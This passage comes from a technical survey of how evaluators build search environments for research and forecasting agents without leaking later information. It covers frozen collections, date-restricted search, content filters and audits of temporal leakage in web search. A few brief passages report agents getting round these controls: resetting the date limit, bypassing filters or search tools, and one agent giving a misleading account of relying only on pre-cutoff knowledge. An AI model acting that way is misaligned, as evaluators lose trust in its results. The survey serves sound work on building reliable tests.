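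Keyword queries do not fully explain BM25's lead. Hu and colleagues also tested SearchR1-32B, an agent that searches in ordinary sentences, and BM25 still did best, at 35.0% against 17.5% and 12.9% for the other two retrievers. The questions may also favour BM25, because they quote the titles of shared references, which appear word for word in the target paper's bibliography.

Small changes to the stored text can also affect scores. When Hu and colleagues added publication details and eight keywords to the top of every document, DR Tulu's score with BM25 and five results per search rose from 75.8% to 84.0%. The manifest should therefore cover the text as the search tool indexes it, not just the original files.

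### Whether a built collection makes search too easy

Unlike a working researcher, an agent searching such a collection can be sure that the answer is there, and it has far fewer irrelevant documents to get past. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* is an extreme case. Its collection has 1,062 documents, consisting of 63 source papers and everything they cite. For each question, the agent has to find the papers that one source paper cites, 17.7 on average, so about one document in 60 is correct.

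Hu and colleagues' results suggest how large the advantage can be. DR Tulu scored 42.0% on the short questions with web search, roughly half its score with BM25 on the built collection. Some of that gap probably comes from the search tools, since BM25 had the full text of every paper and a web search engine may not. But the agent did better on the built collection than on the web in five of the six retriever settings, which suggests that the collection's size and contents also matter.

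Hard negatives are meant to offset this. In a collection with only supporting documents, almost any query about bread would return the one paper on bread. Once the builder adds dozens of pages that match part of the question, the agent has to find the one that matches all of it. GPT-5's results suggest that the negatives in BrowseComp-Plus make search demanding. It scored 59.9% with Google's search on the live web, between its scores with BM25 and embedding search on the fixed collection.

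The negatives in BrowseComp-Plus are pages that Google returned for partial questions, so they are hard in only one particular way. Some may contain useful evidence that nobody labelled. The supporting pages are largely those that o3 could find.

Chen and colleagues checked whether 100,195 documents were enough by adding general web pages until they had 9,771,311. They concluded that the ranking of retrievers and agents stayed the same, but the gaps in accuracy changed. For Qwen3-32B, accuracy fell from 10.4% to 7.1% with embedding search and rose from 3.5% to 5.4% with BM25, so embedding search's lead shrank from about seven points to less than two. Chen and colleagues attribute the rise to BM25's better estimates of how rare each word is. They ran this check on only two agents, both weak, so it gives little evidence of how a strong agent would perform with the larger collection.

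*MExAS* (2026) tested stronger agents on tasks that require finding every relevant document. As the collection grew from 100 to about 10,000 documents, the share that Claude Opus 5.5 found fell only from 84.2% to 81.2%. The share fell further for agents based on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Collection size may therefore matter less as agents improve, although even the full collection was only about a tenth the size of BrowseComp-Plus.

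A collection built around a set of questions also has to grow when new questions are added. *RIVO* (2026) had to add 30,206 documents when it extended BrowseComp-Plus with new questions. The alternative is to use a collection that already exists, as *CORE* (2026) does in two tests. One uses ClimbMix, a web collection of 400 billion tokens that its builders assembled without BrowseComp in mind. The other uses 6,083,989 Wikipedia articles from a snapshot of 1 November 2023. The search is more natural, but the evaluator can keep only questions that can be answered from the collection. The Wikipedia test has 232 such questions.

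### Why the collection has to stay fixed

Live databases change constantly, including their records of old papers. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (Gracia, 2026) measured these changes in PubMed. Gracia runs a program that lists the twenty topics most likely to grow, as seen from a chosen date. On 18 August 2026, Gracia froze 39,994,988 PubMed records in 1,334 files, then computed a fingerprint of the file manifest and had it timestamped.

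Seven weeks later, Gracia downloaded the updates, which added 1,217,031 records, replaced 1,301,505 and deleted 2,326. Gracia then reran the same program for 30 June 2025, a date more than a year in the past. It returned the same twenty topics, but eight were in a different position. The program had earlier reproduced a separate result byte for byte on unchanged data, so the changes to the records must have caused the new order.

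The effect is small and comes from one program and one date, but a research agent may be more sensitive. If two papers swap fifth and sixth place in a tool that shows five results, the agent reads a different paper, and its later searches may change. Evaluators also compare agents over months or years rather than seven weeks. A frozen collection removes this source of variation, although an agent can still behave differently between runs.

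Adding new papers to a collection can reorder the old ones in BM25 search results, because BM25 weights each word by how rare it is in the whole collection. With embedding search, new papers can push old ones down the list but cannot change their order relative to each other.

Freezing a database today does not recreate what it contained in the past. Gracia found that three months after the end of June 2025, PubMed had only 97.9% of the records it now has for that month. A snapshot taken then would miss the rest, and a later one would include records that nobody could have searched at the time. Old records also gain new labels. Nearly a thousand PubMed records completed before 2018 now have a subject heading that did not exist until 2019, and some of the articles with that heading date from 2006. An agent meant to be working in 2010 could learn from the heading what the field later considered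 important. Builders can avoid this by storing only the title and abstract of the right version, without labels that an index added later.

### A fixed collection can still contain the answer

Freezing a collection prevents new material from being added but doesn't remove material already in it. BrowseComp-Plus and SAGE include the answer on purpose because they test whether an agent can find it. In a test of research, a document containing the answer would reduce the task to looking it up.

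A collection that covers several years will contain the answers to many tasks built from it. If an evaluator built a task from a 2021 paper and gave the agent all of Du and colleagues' collection, the agent could receive the source paper and two years of follow-up work. Du and colleagues therefore record a separate date restriction for each case. AstaBench, a suite of tests for research agents, also combines a shared corpus with date limits.

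A source paper can easily enter a collection as a reference of another paper. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, the collection includes the 63 source papers, and each question is the title and abstract of one of them. Unless the search tool withholds that paper, it will be the first result, and its bibliography is the answer. In Kim and colleagues' collection, an early source paper could enter as a reference of a later one, so they use a rule to exclude the source paper from their agents' rankings, in addition to restricting the collection by date.

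The evaluator should apply the cutoff before the retriever picks its top results. If the tool takes the five best matches and then deletes those that are too new, a query close to the source paper may return almost nothing, because the source paper and its follow-ups were the best matches. The agent would then miss older papers it was allowed to read, and it could infer from the short list that its query was close to the answer.

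## Date-restricted search over scholarly databases

Building a frozen collection takes a lot of work, and an agent can only find what the builder stored. A date-restricted search tool instead sends the agent's queries to live scholarly databases. The agent can search tens of millions of papers, but the evaluator has to rely on dates that other organizations assigned.

BioStudyBench covers eight sources this way. PubMed and Europe PMC index biomedical papers, while OpenAlex and Crossref cover scholarly publications in general. GEO holds gene-activity data, ClinicalTrials.gov registers clinical trials, Zenodo stores datasets and other research files, and the Wayback Machine keeps old copies of web pages. The agents need this range because they receive no data files and have to find the data as well as the papers.

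### One query, step by step

One BioStudyBench task is about the link between magnesium in the blood and depression, and uses data from NHANES, a US health survey. Suppose the task's cutoff is 10 August 2026 and an agent working on it searches PubMed for "serum magnesium depression".

The agent provides the search words and the tool adds the cutoff. This has to happen in code that the agent cannot edit, because an agent that could fill in the date could also ask for a later one. *Investor's Last Exam* (2026), a test of investment research as of a past date, releases a version v of a document only if:

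a(v) < C, where C = min(t_c, t_auth)

Here a(v) is the time the version became available, t_c is the task's cutoff, and t_auth is a separate limit on what the run is authorized to access. The service uses the earlier of the two limits, so a mistake in one cannot give the run access beyond the other.

The date cutoff doesn't work if the agent can bypass the search tool, which it could do by querying PubMed directly with a few lines of Python. Li and colleagues therefore turned off web search and limited the agent's shell, the command line where it runs programs, to approved hosts for public data and software packages. Each run's workspace contains only that run's files, and the source paper's findings are stored elsewhere.

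The tool then sends the query and the cutoff date to PubMed, so the database can fill its results with older papers.

PubMed's results still need checking, because a paper from September 2026 could have a placeholder date of 1 January and pass the date limit. Li and colleagues re-check every returned date, but this can catch the error only if the check uses more than the faulty date field. For example, it could look up the paper in another database or treat 1 January as an unknown date.

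If a document has a date but no time, *Investor's Last Exam* treats it as available only after that day ends. A search with a cutoff at any time on 10 August therefore excludes such a document dated 10 August.

If the tool returns text, it also has to choose a version. The tool built by Miao and colleagues returns each abstract with a link to the exact version and a hash of its content, so an evaluator can later confirm what the agent read. *Investor's Last Exam* by default chooses the version before it matches the query. If a tool instead matched the query against today's text and then returned the old text, a paper could appear because of a term its authors added after the cutoff, which would give the agent a hint that the paper had turned out to be relevant.

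Database records can also link to later papers. The record for a 2019 paper on magnesium may list the papers that cite it, and the source paper may be among them. Li and colleagues remove such links. Citation counts leak less information, but they still show which older papers later researchers found useful.

The tool also applies a blocklist for each task, containing the source paper's DOI, its identifiers in PubMed and PubMed Central (a free archive of full texts), and its URLs on the publisher's site. This keeps the paper out of the search results even if every database has the wrong date for it.

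The agent then receives the remaining results, and the system logs the call. The same rules have to apply if the agent goes on to open a paper by its identifier or download a file. In *Investor's Last Exam*, they cover search, direct reads, downloads and cached results, and the service filters data files that span several publication dates before the agent gets them. Without these rules, a result cached for reuse during a task with a September cutoff could easily leak into a task with a July cutoff.

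Software often responds to a failed request by trying another source, which can also let in material from after the cutoff date. The tool built by Miao and colleagues never falls back on the live web, even if the search service fails.

### What the checks in BioStudyBench show

Li and colleagues report that 17,429 tool calls returned 8,071 records, none dated after the cutoff. Since the tools are built to discard records with later dates, this result mostly confirms that the filter worked as designed. The check is still useful because a bug in the tool for one database could have let late records through unnoticed. But a record whose date is wrongly early would pass the check.

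The agents also read fairly little. Eight models attempted each of 25 tasks three times with tools, for a total of 600 runs. If the count covers all of these runs, each received about 13 records on average. Having agents read hundreds of papers would be a harder test of the filter.

The figure also doesn't cover later edits to a record's text. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), which describes a system for predicting events, notes that web pages often keep their original date after an update. Its system adds a second filter that removes the date information and has a language model judge from the remaining text whether a result describes anything after the cutoff. The problem is probably smaller in PubMed, because journals rarely change a published abstract. It is more serious for ClinicalTrials.gov, where sponsors can add results years after registering a trial.

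After each run, an audit checks every identifier the agent encountered against Europe PMC and Crossref and flags any document that first became public after the cutoff. This can catch a record that had the wrong date in one database and the right date in another. It will miss an error that both databases share, and the search tools already use both.

The audit includes identifiers that the agent cited from memory. Every source paper in BioStudyBench is newer than the models' stated knowledge cutoffs, so if an agent cited a paper from after the task's cutoff without finding it, the model's training data would probably extend further than its developer says.

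Li and colleagues warn that filtering by date and host may not exclude every source that contains the answer. The shell, for instance, restricts access by host but not by date. A health agency might publish summary statistics on the same server as the survey data, and an agent could copy a figure instead of computing it.

### One corpus for every agent

*AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) uses date-restricted search mainly to compare agents fairly. It gives every agent the same tools over one shared corpus, so that no agent wins just by having a better collection of papers. Agents can search for papers by topic or title, search the full text for passages, look up authors and their papers, fetch records, and list the papers that cite a given paper.

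The corpus belongs to the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which says it contains more than 225 million papers and 2.4 billion citation links. Passage search covers the full text of about 12 million publications, or roughly one in 19. For the rest, an agent has only the record and the abstract, if there is one.

Each literature test in the suite has its own limit, which applies to all its questions:

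| Test | Task | Limit on the literature |
|---|---|---|
| PaperFindingBench | Find computer science papers that match a request | Before 1 June 2025 |
| ScholarQA-CS2 | Write long answers to computer science questions | Before 1 May 2025 |
| LitQA2 (two tests) | Find biology papers or answer questions from them | Before 17 October 2024 |
| ArxivDIGESTables-Clean | Build a table comparing given papers | Only the listed papers |

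The dates roughly match when the tests were made and do not appear to have changed. Ai2's *AstaBench* (2025) reports that an October 2025 update adjusted the instructions for the paper search tasks. *Competing at Every Price Point with Agentic Evolution* (Borthwick, 2026) reports leaderboard results from 20 November 2026 on the same 267 PaperFindingBench queries.

A common cutoff makes scores from different months comparable. Without it, an agent tested in 2026 could find papers that did not exist when the evaluators wrote the grading criteria. According to the documentation of Ai2's *AstaBench*, agents that use search tools other than those supplied by the task may score lower even if they return relevant papers. The documentation also says that if an agent brings a tool with the same name as a supplied one, the software keeps the task's version and its date limit.

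Agents may still use other tools, but the leaderboard labels each agent by the tools it used. "Standard" means that the agent used only the supplied tools. "Custom interface" means that it used its own tools but still accessed the literature through the dated corpus. "Fully custom" covers everything else. Entrants declare the category when they submit, so the comparison depends partly on honest reporting.

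In Borthwick's results on PaperFindingBench, a general-purpose agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.374 with the standard tools. Borthwick's best agent, which combines six models and was designed for this task by an automated process, scored 0.501 with the same tools. Both agents searched the same library, so a better library cannot explain the gap.

A shared cutoff does not hide source papers published before it. For example, a tool limited to papers from before 1 June 2025 could return the February 2025 preprint on emergent misalignment. This is not a problem in PaperFindingBench, where the agent is supposed to find the papers. An evaluator using the tool to test whether an agent could rediscover the finding would need a cutoff earlier than the preprint.

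The date cutoff also has to apply to the citation tool's list of citing papers. Borthwick's best agent follows citations in both directions from promising papers, which is good practice in a literature search. In a test with a hidden source paper, however, this could lead an agent from an older paper to the source paper that cites it.

A date limit also does not prevent the changes to old records that Gracia found in PubMed, so two agents tested a year apart may get slightly different results for the same query.

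### Filtering live results by content

Jung and colleagues addressed a harder problem because their agents search the open web as well as a scholarly database. Their system, SciConHarness, gives agents Google search, a tool that opens web pages, and a search of open-access papers. A server-side filter checks each result before the agent sees it.

For the two search tools, the filter drops a result in any of three cases:

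- Its address belongs to a site that hosts the Cochrane reviews.
- Its title contains "Cochrane" or matches the title of a Cochrane review.
- It appeared after the review under test.

When the agent opens a page, the filter blocks it if the text contains the word "Cochrane" or the title of the review. Jung and colleagues accept that this removes some legitimate material. The filter might block a clinical trial report just for citing an unrelated Cochrane review. The page tool has no date rule, so a news story that paraphrases the conclusion without naming Cochrane or the review can get through.

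To test the filter, they checked 150 logged outputs by hand, with 25 blocked and 25 unblocked outputs for each tool. Precision is the share of blocked outputs that contained a leak, and recall is the share of leaks that the filter blocked. The error counts below are calculated from these rates and the sample sizes.

| Tool | Blocked by mistake | Leaks missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
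| Google search | 2 | 0 | 0.920 | 1.000 |
| Opening web pages | 3 | 1 | 0.880 | 0.957 |
| Paper search | 0 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.962 |
| All | 5 | 2 | 0.933 | 0.972 |

The filter caught every copy of the reviews under test. The leaks it missed were indirect, such as news coverage of a review.

The recall of 0.972 depends on the even split between blocked and passed outputs. If the filter blocked only a fifth of outputs in practice, the same error rates would give a recall of about 0.90. The filtering rate for Google search ranged from 49.6% to 81.8%, depending on the agent. It was lower for the other tools, where the two misses occurred.

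Small error rates also add up over a long search. Two of the 75 outputs that passed contained leaks, a rate of 2.7%. At that rate, an agent that received ten such outputs on one question would have roughly a one-in-four chance of seeing at least one leak. Ten outputs is not an extreme case, since GPT-5.1 made about 14 tool calls per question with the filter off. The estimate is only a rough guide, because two cases are too few to pin down the rate and leaks probably cluster on reviews that attracted press attention.

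Agents can also find earlier versions of a review. Cochrane sometimes changes a review's title when updating it, so the title rule can miss the old version, and the date rule admits it. Jung and colleagues point out that human experts also build on the previous version when they update a review. This is a fair argument that the test is realistic, but they also cite research showing that most updates leave the conclusions unchanged, so an agent that finds the old version may have found most of the answer.

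The filter also works only if the evaluator controls the search tool. Perplexity's agents use the company's own search and cannot connect to SciConHarness, so Jung and colleagues used Perplexity's filters instead. They call this a best-effort substitute and caution that the results may not be perfectly comparable with those of the other agents.

Rules like these also need regular maintenance, as when Jung and colleagues extended the filter after an agent had found a way around it.

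### Why a blocklist and a date rule catch different leaks

PaperBench, which tests agents on replicating AI research papers, uses blocklists but no date restriction. According to Li and colleagues, each paper has a list of prohibited code repositories, and the agent can otherwise use the web freely. This suits the task because the agent already has the paper, so its findings don't need to be hidden, and the main shortcut would be to copy existing code.

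In a test of whether an agent can rediscover a known result, such as emergent misalignment, a blocklist misses the review articles, blog posts and later papers that restate the finding. A date rule excludes all of these, including ones the evaluator has never heard of. It fails when a date is wrong, but a blocklist can still exclude the source paper by its identifier or URL.

| Document | Date rule | Blocklist of the source paper |
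|---|---|---|
| The source paper, correctly dated | Excludes it | Excludes it |
| The source paper, with a date that is too early | Lets it through | Excludes it |
| A later article that restates the finding | Excludes it | Lets it through |
| An old page that someone later updated with the finding | Lets it through | Lets it through |
| Recent software documentation that the agent needs | Excludes it | Lets it through |

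Only a check of the content can catch the updated page. SciConHarness checks for certain words, which takes little compute but misses paraphrases. The forecasting system's language model can recognize paraphrases, but it can also make mistakes. It also needs a clue in the text that the information is new, and a sentence that states a scientific finding without a date may not contain one.

ResearchGym (Garikaparthi and colleagues), in the last row of the table, uses both methods with agents that have to write and debug code. Its search tool returns only pages published before 31 December 2024, and each task has a list of blocked web addresses. Garikaparthi and colleagues worried that the date limit might hide documentation the agents needed for debugging, but did not see this happen in their runs.

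Another reason they kept the blocklist is that some agents come with a search tool that has no date filter. They give the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which lets an evaluator block particular addresses but not pages published after a given date. An evaluator who uses its built-in search therefore has to rely on the blocklist alone.

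## How later information gets through web search date filters

Most large web search engines can limit results to pages from before a given date. In Google, a user adds an operator such as "before:2021-11-11" to the query. The filter uses a single date for each page, but a page can contain information much newer than its date, so the filter doesn't reliably restrict an agent to the web as it was before the cutoff.

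### What the filter acts on

Google describes the operator as finding documents "last updated before" the chosen date, but it often has to estimate when a site published or significantly updated a page. It uses several factors because any one of them can be wrong. These can include a date printed on the page and dates that the site's owner puts in the page's code.

When Google launched its date operators in 2019, it warned that users might find dates that were "incorrect or imprecise", the search news site Search Engine Roundtable reported. The operators were still in beta six years later, according to the site's article *Google before* (2025). Google's Danny Sullivan explained that some sites give no dates and others do not indicate that they have updated an old page.

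Better dates would not be enough, because one date cannot describe a page whose content keeps changing. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (Chai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Yahoo Finance's price history for a company's shares. The page has a fixed address and an old date in the search index, so a date filter lets it through, but its price table runs up to the present. The agent may not need to open the page to see later information. In one run with unrestricted search, an agent asked for the closing value of Japan's Nikkei index on a certain day copied the number from the preview in the search results.

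A search engine that had the exact time of every page's last edit could exclude pages edited after the cutoff. But it would also exclude everything useful those pages contained before the cutoff, because the link leads only to the current version.

### An audit of Google and DuckDuckGo

El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how often later information gets through. They studied retrospective forecasting, in which a model predicts events whose outcomes the evaluators already know. They used 393 resolved questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus and set each question's cutoff to the day it opened. A language model wrote 10 to 20 search queries per question. The researchers used Google's `before:` operator to collect about 100 pages per question, or 38,879 in total. They repeated the process with DuckDuckGo's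 date filter, which returned usable results for 389 of the questions, and collected 34,454 pages.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b then scored every page from 0 to 4, given the question, the correct answer, the cutoff and the page's text. The table shows the share of questions for which at least one page reached each score.

| Score | Later information on the page | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, or none that matters to the question | – | – |
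| 1 or higher | On the topic, but no help with the answer | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| 2 or higher | A weak hint | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| 3 or higher | A major clue, or the answer to part of the question | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| 4 | The answer itself | 41.0% | 54.8% |

Two people labelled 134 of the pages to check the judge. The judge's scores matched theirs in 76.1% of cases, counting scores of 0 and 1 as equal. The weighted kappa was 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement. This measure penalizes large differences more than small ones, so a value this high implies that most disagreements were between neighbouring scores.

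That is good agreement, but even rare errors by the judge could greatly change the percentages in the table, because a question counts as leaky if any one of about 100 pages is leaky. If the judge wrongly gave a score of 3 to one page in 200, about 39% of questions would appear to have a major leak even if none did. The labelled sample cannot rule out an error rate of that size, because it contained at least 19 pages for each score, while pages that reveal the answer are rare in the full collection. El Lahib and colleagues also used the labels while refining the judge's instructions. The judge may also have missed leaks in very long pages, because it was given only selected passages from them.

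The table also shows what an agent could find among 100 pages, but an agent that opens only five will often miss the one with the answer. About a third of all pages (33.2% on Google and 34.5% on DuckDuckGo) contained some later information, but much of it did not help answer the question.

### What the leaks do to forecasts

El Lahib and colleagues measured the effect on accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability p and the outcome y, averaged over all questions:

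Brier score = average of (p − y)²

The outcome y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 80% for an event that happens scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

They had gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, after its knowledge cutoff, and varied which of the pages from Google it received.

| Pages the model received | Average number | Mean Brier score | Median Brier score |
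|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.244 | 0.090 |
| Pages without later information | 73.5 | 0.242 | 0.102 |
| Scores 2 to 4 | 9.6 | 0.128 | 0.023 |
| Scores 3 and 4 | 4.8 | 0.108 | 0.014 |
| Score 4 only | 2.6 | 0.129 | 0.014 |

Strongly leaking pages cut the mean error by more than half. On a typical question, judging by the medians, the model put a probability of about 70% on the correct outcome without any pages and about 88% with strongly leaking pages. The mean error without pages is close to that of a coin flip because some forecasts were confident and wrong.

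The inflation in an ordinary test with date-filtered search is probably smaller than this. El Lahib and colleagues chose the 93 questions because each had at least one page that revealed the answer, and only 41% of questions had such a page on Google. They also gave the model only the leaking pages, whereas an agent would have had to pick them out from dozens of others.

The judge and the forecaster were also the same model, so if the judge misread a page as revealing the outcome, the forecaster may have misread it in the same way. Because the judge knew the correct answer, any clean pages it mistook for leaks probably pointed to the right outcome and would have improved the forecasts.

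The clean pages barely helped at all, but legitimate research may still be useful for forecasting. Sites are most likely to update the pages that follow an issue closely, so removing every updated page probably also removes much of the best old evidence. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, point out a further problem with removing such pages. An article may have pointed to the wrong outcome until its publisher updated it. It could have misled a forecaster working at the time, but an agent in a retrospective test never sees it, and so appears more skilful than it is.

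### Four routes past the filter

El Lahib and colleagues illustrate four routes by which later information reached their results, though they do not count how common each one is.

The simplest way for later information to get through is in a page that was updated after it was first published. One forecasting question, opened in November 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental ballistic missile before 2024. A date-filtered Google search returned a database of North Korean missile launches that had first appeared in 2017, but its maintainers had kept adding launches through 2023.

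Panels of related articles can leak the answer even if the article itself has not been edited. For the same question, Google returned a 2016 article whose main text had no later information, but a list of related articles on the page mentioned a missile launch in December 2023.

Some pages have metadata that gives the wrong date. Another question from November 2021 asked whether a further state would join NATO before 2024. The results included a Council on Foreign Relations page that tracked candidates in the 2020 US election. The page said it was last updated in 2020, but its text mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. An evaluator who checked the date on the page would have accepted it. Paleka and colleagues found a similar case when they searched Google for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese organization that won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and limited the results to between January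 and September 2024. Google returned a page dated 14 January that highlighted the prize, which the Nobel committee announced in October.

Finally, a page can reveal an outcome by what it leaves out. One question from October 2021 was whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024. Google returned a CNN timeline of the conflict between the two countries from 1951 to 2025 that lists no war, so a reader can infer that there was none. The omission is not why the page got past the date filter, and a simple check of its address, which contains "2025/06", would have caught it. But a second check that looks for a statement of the outcome can miss pages like this, because they contain none.

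### Rankings shaped by later events

Paleka and colleagues describe a fifth route, ranking bias, which can leak information even if every page is old and unchanged. When a user limits a search to 2022, Google ranks the old pages with its current system rather than the one it used in 2022. The current system reflects what has become important since, so the selection of pages can hint at what happened later.

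They looked for it by searching for terms that later events made famous:

- A search for "wuhan", limited to before December 2018, prominently returned pages about the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became widely known only during the COVID-19 pandemic.
- A search for "jan 6", limited to before 2020, returned an article on how the US Electoral College works, a year or more before the attack on the Capitol gave the date its political meaning.
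- A search for "Yamal" in the first half of 2022 returned, among its top five results, a discussion on a Barcelona fans' forum about the footballer Lamine Yamal, then 14 years old.

With the same date limit, a search for "October 7" returned articles about conflict in the Middle East, while a comparison search for "June 18" returned ordinary pages about the date.

These are single searches, and Paleka and colleagues present the bias as a strong hypothesis. To confirm it, they would need to know what Google returned for the same searches at the time. Google may have returned some of these results even without the bias. A search for "TV show fantasy" limited to before 2011 returned a discussion of the *Game of Thrones* book, but the television series was already in production in 2010.

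Ranking bias is harder to remove than the other leaks because no single page contains anything a filter could catch. It also persists if an evaluator stores old pages but ranks them with a live search engine. Paleka and colleagues suggest using either a simple word-counting formula such as BM25, which contains no information about later events, or an embedding model from before the cutoff. They warn that either choice may make the search much worse.

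### Why older cutoffs leak more

The share of Google pages with later information was 46.3% for questions that opened in 2021 and 46.5% for 2022. It fell to 34.5% for 2023 and 26.6% for 2025 (the set has no questions from 2024). DuckDuckGo's rates followed the same pattern, falling from 47.1% for 2021 to 27.7% for 2025.

El Lahib and colleagues attribute this to the time that has passed since the cutoff. In the several years since a 2021 cutoff, a page's owner may have edited it, or a new headline may have appeared beside it. The explanation is plausible, but the questions for each year also covered different subjects, and some subjects attract more updates than others. The rates for 2021 and 2022 are also almost identical, despite the extra year.

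A more recent study, *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026), fits the pattern. It set Google's date filter to before 1 July 2026 and was published in October, so the pages had only a few months to change. In 16.0% of 302,561 page reviews, a language model still rejected the page for disclosing later information. This figure is only roughly comparable with the 2025 one because the two studies used different judges and questions, and Wang, Wang and Deng counted a page again each time a search returned it.

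Tests for research agents mostly use recent cutoffs, which keeps their leak rates at the lower end of the range. Even so, a filter that lets through later information on one page in six is far from safe.

### Adding a second filter

A language model that checks each result's content can catch most of what the date filter misses. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* uses such a model to filter results from the search engine Brave. A second model reviewed 2,272 results and found that 341 of them (15%) leaked later information. The content filter had removed 320 of these. The remaining 21 made up about 1.5% of the results that reached the agent, and they appeared for 14 of the 76 questions on which it searched the web.

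*OracleProto* (2026) reports a similar leak rate after filtering, with better verification. Of 10,000 results that passed its filters, a model identified 137 (1.37%) as leaks. Human reviewers confirmed all 137 and found no leaks in a sample of 1,000 others.

Filtering out leaks also removes usable evidence. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, the filter removed 577 results that the second model considered clean, 30% of all the results it considered clean. One was a page on the usual weather in Dijon, which the filter rejected because it mentioned June 2025. The second model made mistakes too. For example, it counted a page about Ethiopia as a leak because of a link to a later report, although the link's title revealed only the report's subject and date.

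Evaluators also have to decide whether to give the filter the answer. Chai and colleagues do, which makes it easier to recognize a page that reveals the outcome. But the filter can then remove a legitimate prediction because it matches the answer. Wang, Wang and Deng note that Chai and colleagues' filter blocked a forecast of award nominations published two days before the announcement. Their own filter is given neither the question nor the answer and judges only the timing. They also hide the search engine's titles and previews from the agent, because the engine generates them when the search is run, after the cutoff date.

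A filter that is given the answer would probably do more harm in a test built from a source paper. The earlier papers closest to the finding would look most like leaks, but a researcher would most need to read them.

### From news to scientific literature

El Lahib and colleagues studied only forecasting questions, so it is a matter of inference which routes also affect searches for scientific papers.

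Updated pages almost certainly expose later information in scholarly searches too. A link to a preprint usually opens the latest version, and researchers keep editing project pages and code repositories after a paper comes out. Publishers' websites list citing papers and recommended reading, which can reveal later work just as related-article panels do, though a tool that returns only titles and abstracts avoids these lists. Wrong dates are also a problem in scholarly databases, but evaluators can check them more easily there than on ordinary web pages.

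Ranking bias may be worse for papers than for news. Citation counts grow after publication, so a search engine that uses them in ranking will favour the old papers that later work built on. An agent looking for a promising method would then find the successful one ranked far above the failed ones, even if the tool hides the counts.

Omissions that hint at later events probably matter less for research tasks. They help answer whether something happened by a deadline, but most research tasks are about what an experiment shows. They could still matter in tests like ForeSci, where agents predict which research directions will gain momentum. For example, if a recently updated survey leaves out a method, that suggests few people took it up.

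Xian, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring temporal effects of agent knowledge by date-controlled tool use*, tested date-limited Google searches on a scientific writing task. They masked half or three-quarters of the words in abstracts of papers that reported scientific breakthroughs, and had agents fill the gaps. The agents saw only search previews, with a date limit set three years before the paper's publication, at publication, or three years after. The researchers scored each completed abstract by how close its meaning was to the original's, with 1 being a perfect match.

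Scores did not consistently rise as the date limit moved later, though they should have risen clearly if the later searches had supplied the missing text. The table gives the results for GPT-4o, the strongest of the three models.

| Year of the papers | Words masked | Three years before | At publication | Three years after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Half | 0.911 | 0.931 | 0.944 |
| 2003 | Three-quarters | 0.867 | 0.842 | 0.846 |
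| 2015 | Half | 0.928 | 0.912 | 0.928 |
| 2015 | Three-quarters | 0.796 | 0.842 | 0.863 |

This is weak evidence that search dates don't matter. Each year has at most about 20 papers, and the models are now old. All these papers had been public for years when the models were trained, so an agent could fill gaps from memory. El Lahib and colleagues' results suggest that Google's filter may also have let later pages into the earliest condition, which would make the three conditions look more alike than they should.

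One logged run shows how the agent's memory interferes. The abstract was about the Denisovans, an extinct group of humans identified from remains in a Siberian cave. The agent found nothing when its search was limited to before 2004. It concluded that the discovery must have come later and filled the gaps from what it described as general knowledge up to 2004. But it had already recognized the discovery, which it could not have learned about from any search result from before 2004.

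Xian and colleagues also found that agents tended to reset the date limit while working. In their setup, the agent itself passed the date to the search tool as a setting, so they had to add an instruction forbidding agents to change it.

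## Stored copies of the web searched as of a past date

Some search tools work from stored copies of web pages instead of the live web. For an address u and a cutoff date C, such a tool returns:

copy(u, C) = the capture of u with the latest capture time s such that s < C

A date filter can only return today's version of a page or leave the page out. A copy of the database of North Korean missile launches saved in October 2021, before the November 2021 cutoff, would have every launch listed by then and none from later.

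The capture time is more trustworthy than a date printed on the page because the crawler records it when it saves the text. Stored copies therefore avoid the problems caused by later edits, new sidebar headlines and false dates, but not those caused by rankings shaped by later events. They can also be out of date. If a crawler last saved a page in March and the cutoff is in November, the agent misses eight months of edits made before the cutoff.

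### From capture to page fetch

Bosse, Evans and colleagues (2025) built a tool of this kind, called RetroSearch, at FutureSearch, a company that develops research and forecasting agents. They describe it in detail in *Deep Research Bench*, which presents a test of 89 web research tasks, such as finding a reliable figure, tracing a claim to its original source or compiling a dataset.

Bosse and colleagues captured pages for each task in advance. For a task about notable cybersecurity incidents, a program first searched for background, then for ransomware attacks, data breaches and annual security reports, and then expanded each search in the same way. The team did not use an agent for this step because it might have stored mainly the pages that similar agents would look for. The median number of stored pages per task ranges from 9,993 for checking a claim to 110,946 for gathering evidence.

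The store keeps the original page code and a cleaned text version, which agents normally read. A run can also use pages captured for other tasks if they fall within the same time window.

RetroSearch sends an agent's query to Google and keeps only the results for which it has a stored copy. Google's previews could quote the current version of a page, so RetroSearch replaces them with previews that a language model writes from the stored text. The model receives only the first 5,096 characters of each page, so a preview can omit a relevant passage further down. If the agent opens a result, it receives the stored text.

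If the store has no copy of a page, RetroSearch looks in other archives, mainly Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. If it finds no copy there either, it drops the page from the results. Loading the live page instead would keep it in the results, but could also show the agent edits made after the cutoff date.

Missing pages can distort scores in either direction. Every agent may fail a task if the stored copy lacks a page with key information, and the task becomes too easy if the misleading pages are missing. Bosse and colleagues consider the second problem especially important, because a builder can easily predict the path to the right answer but not the many paths to wrong ones.

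### Ranking stored pages with a live search engine

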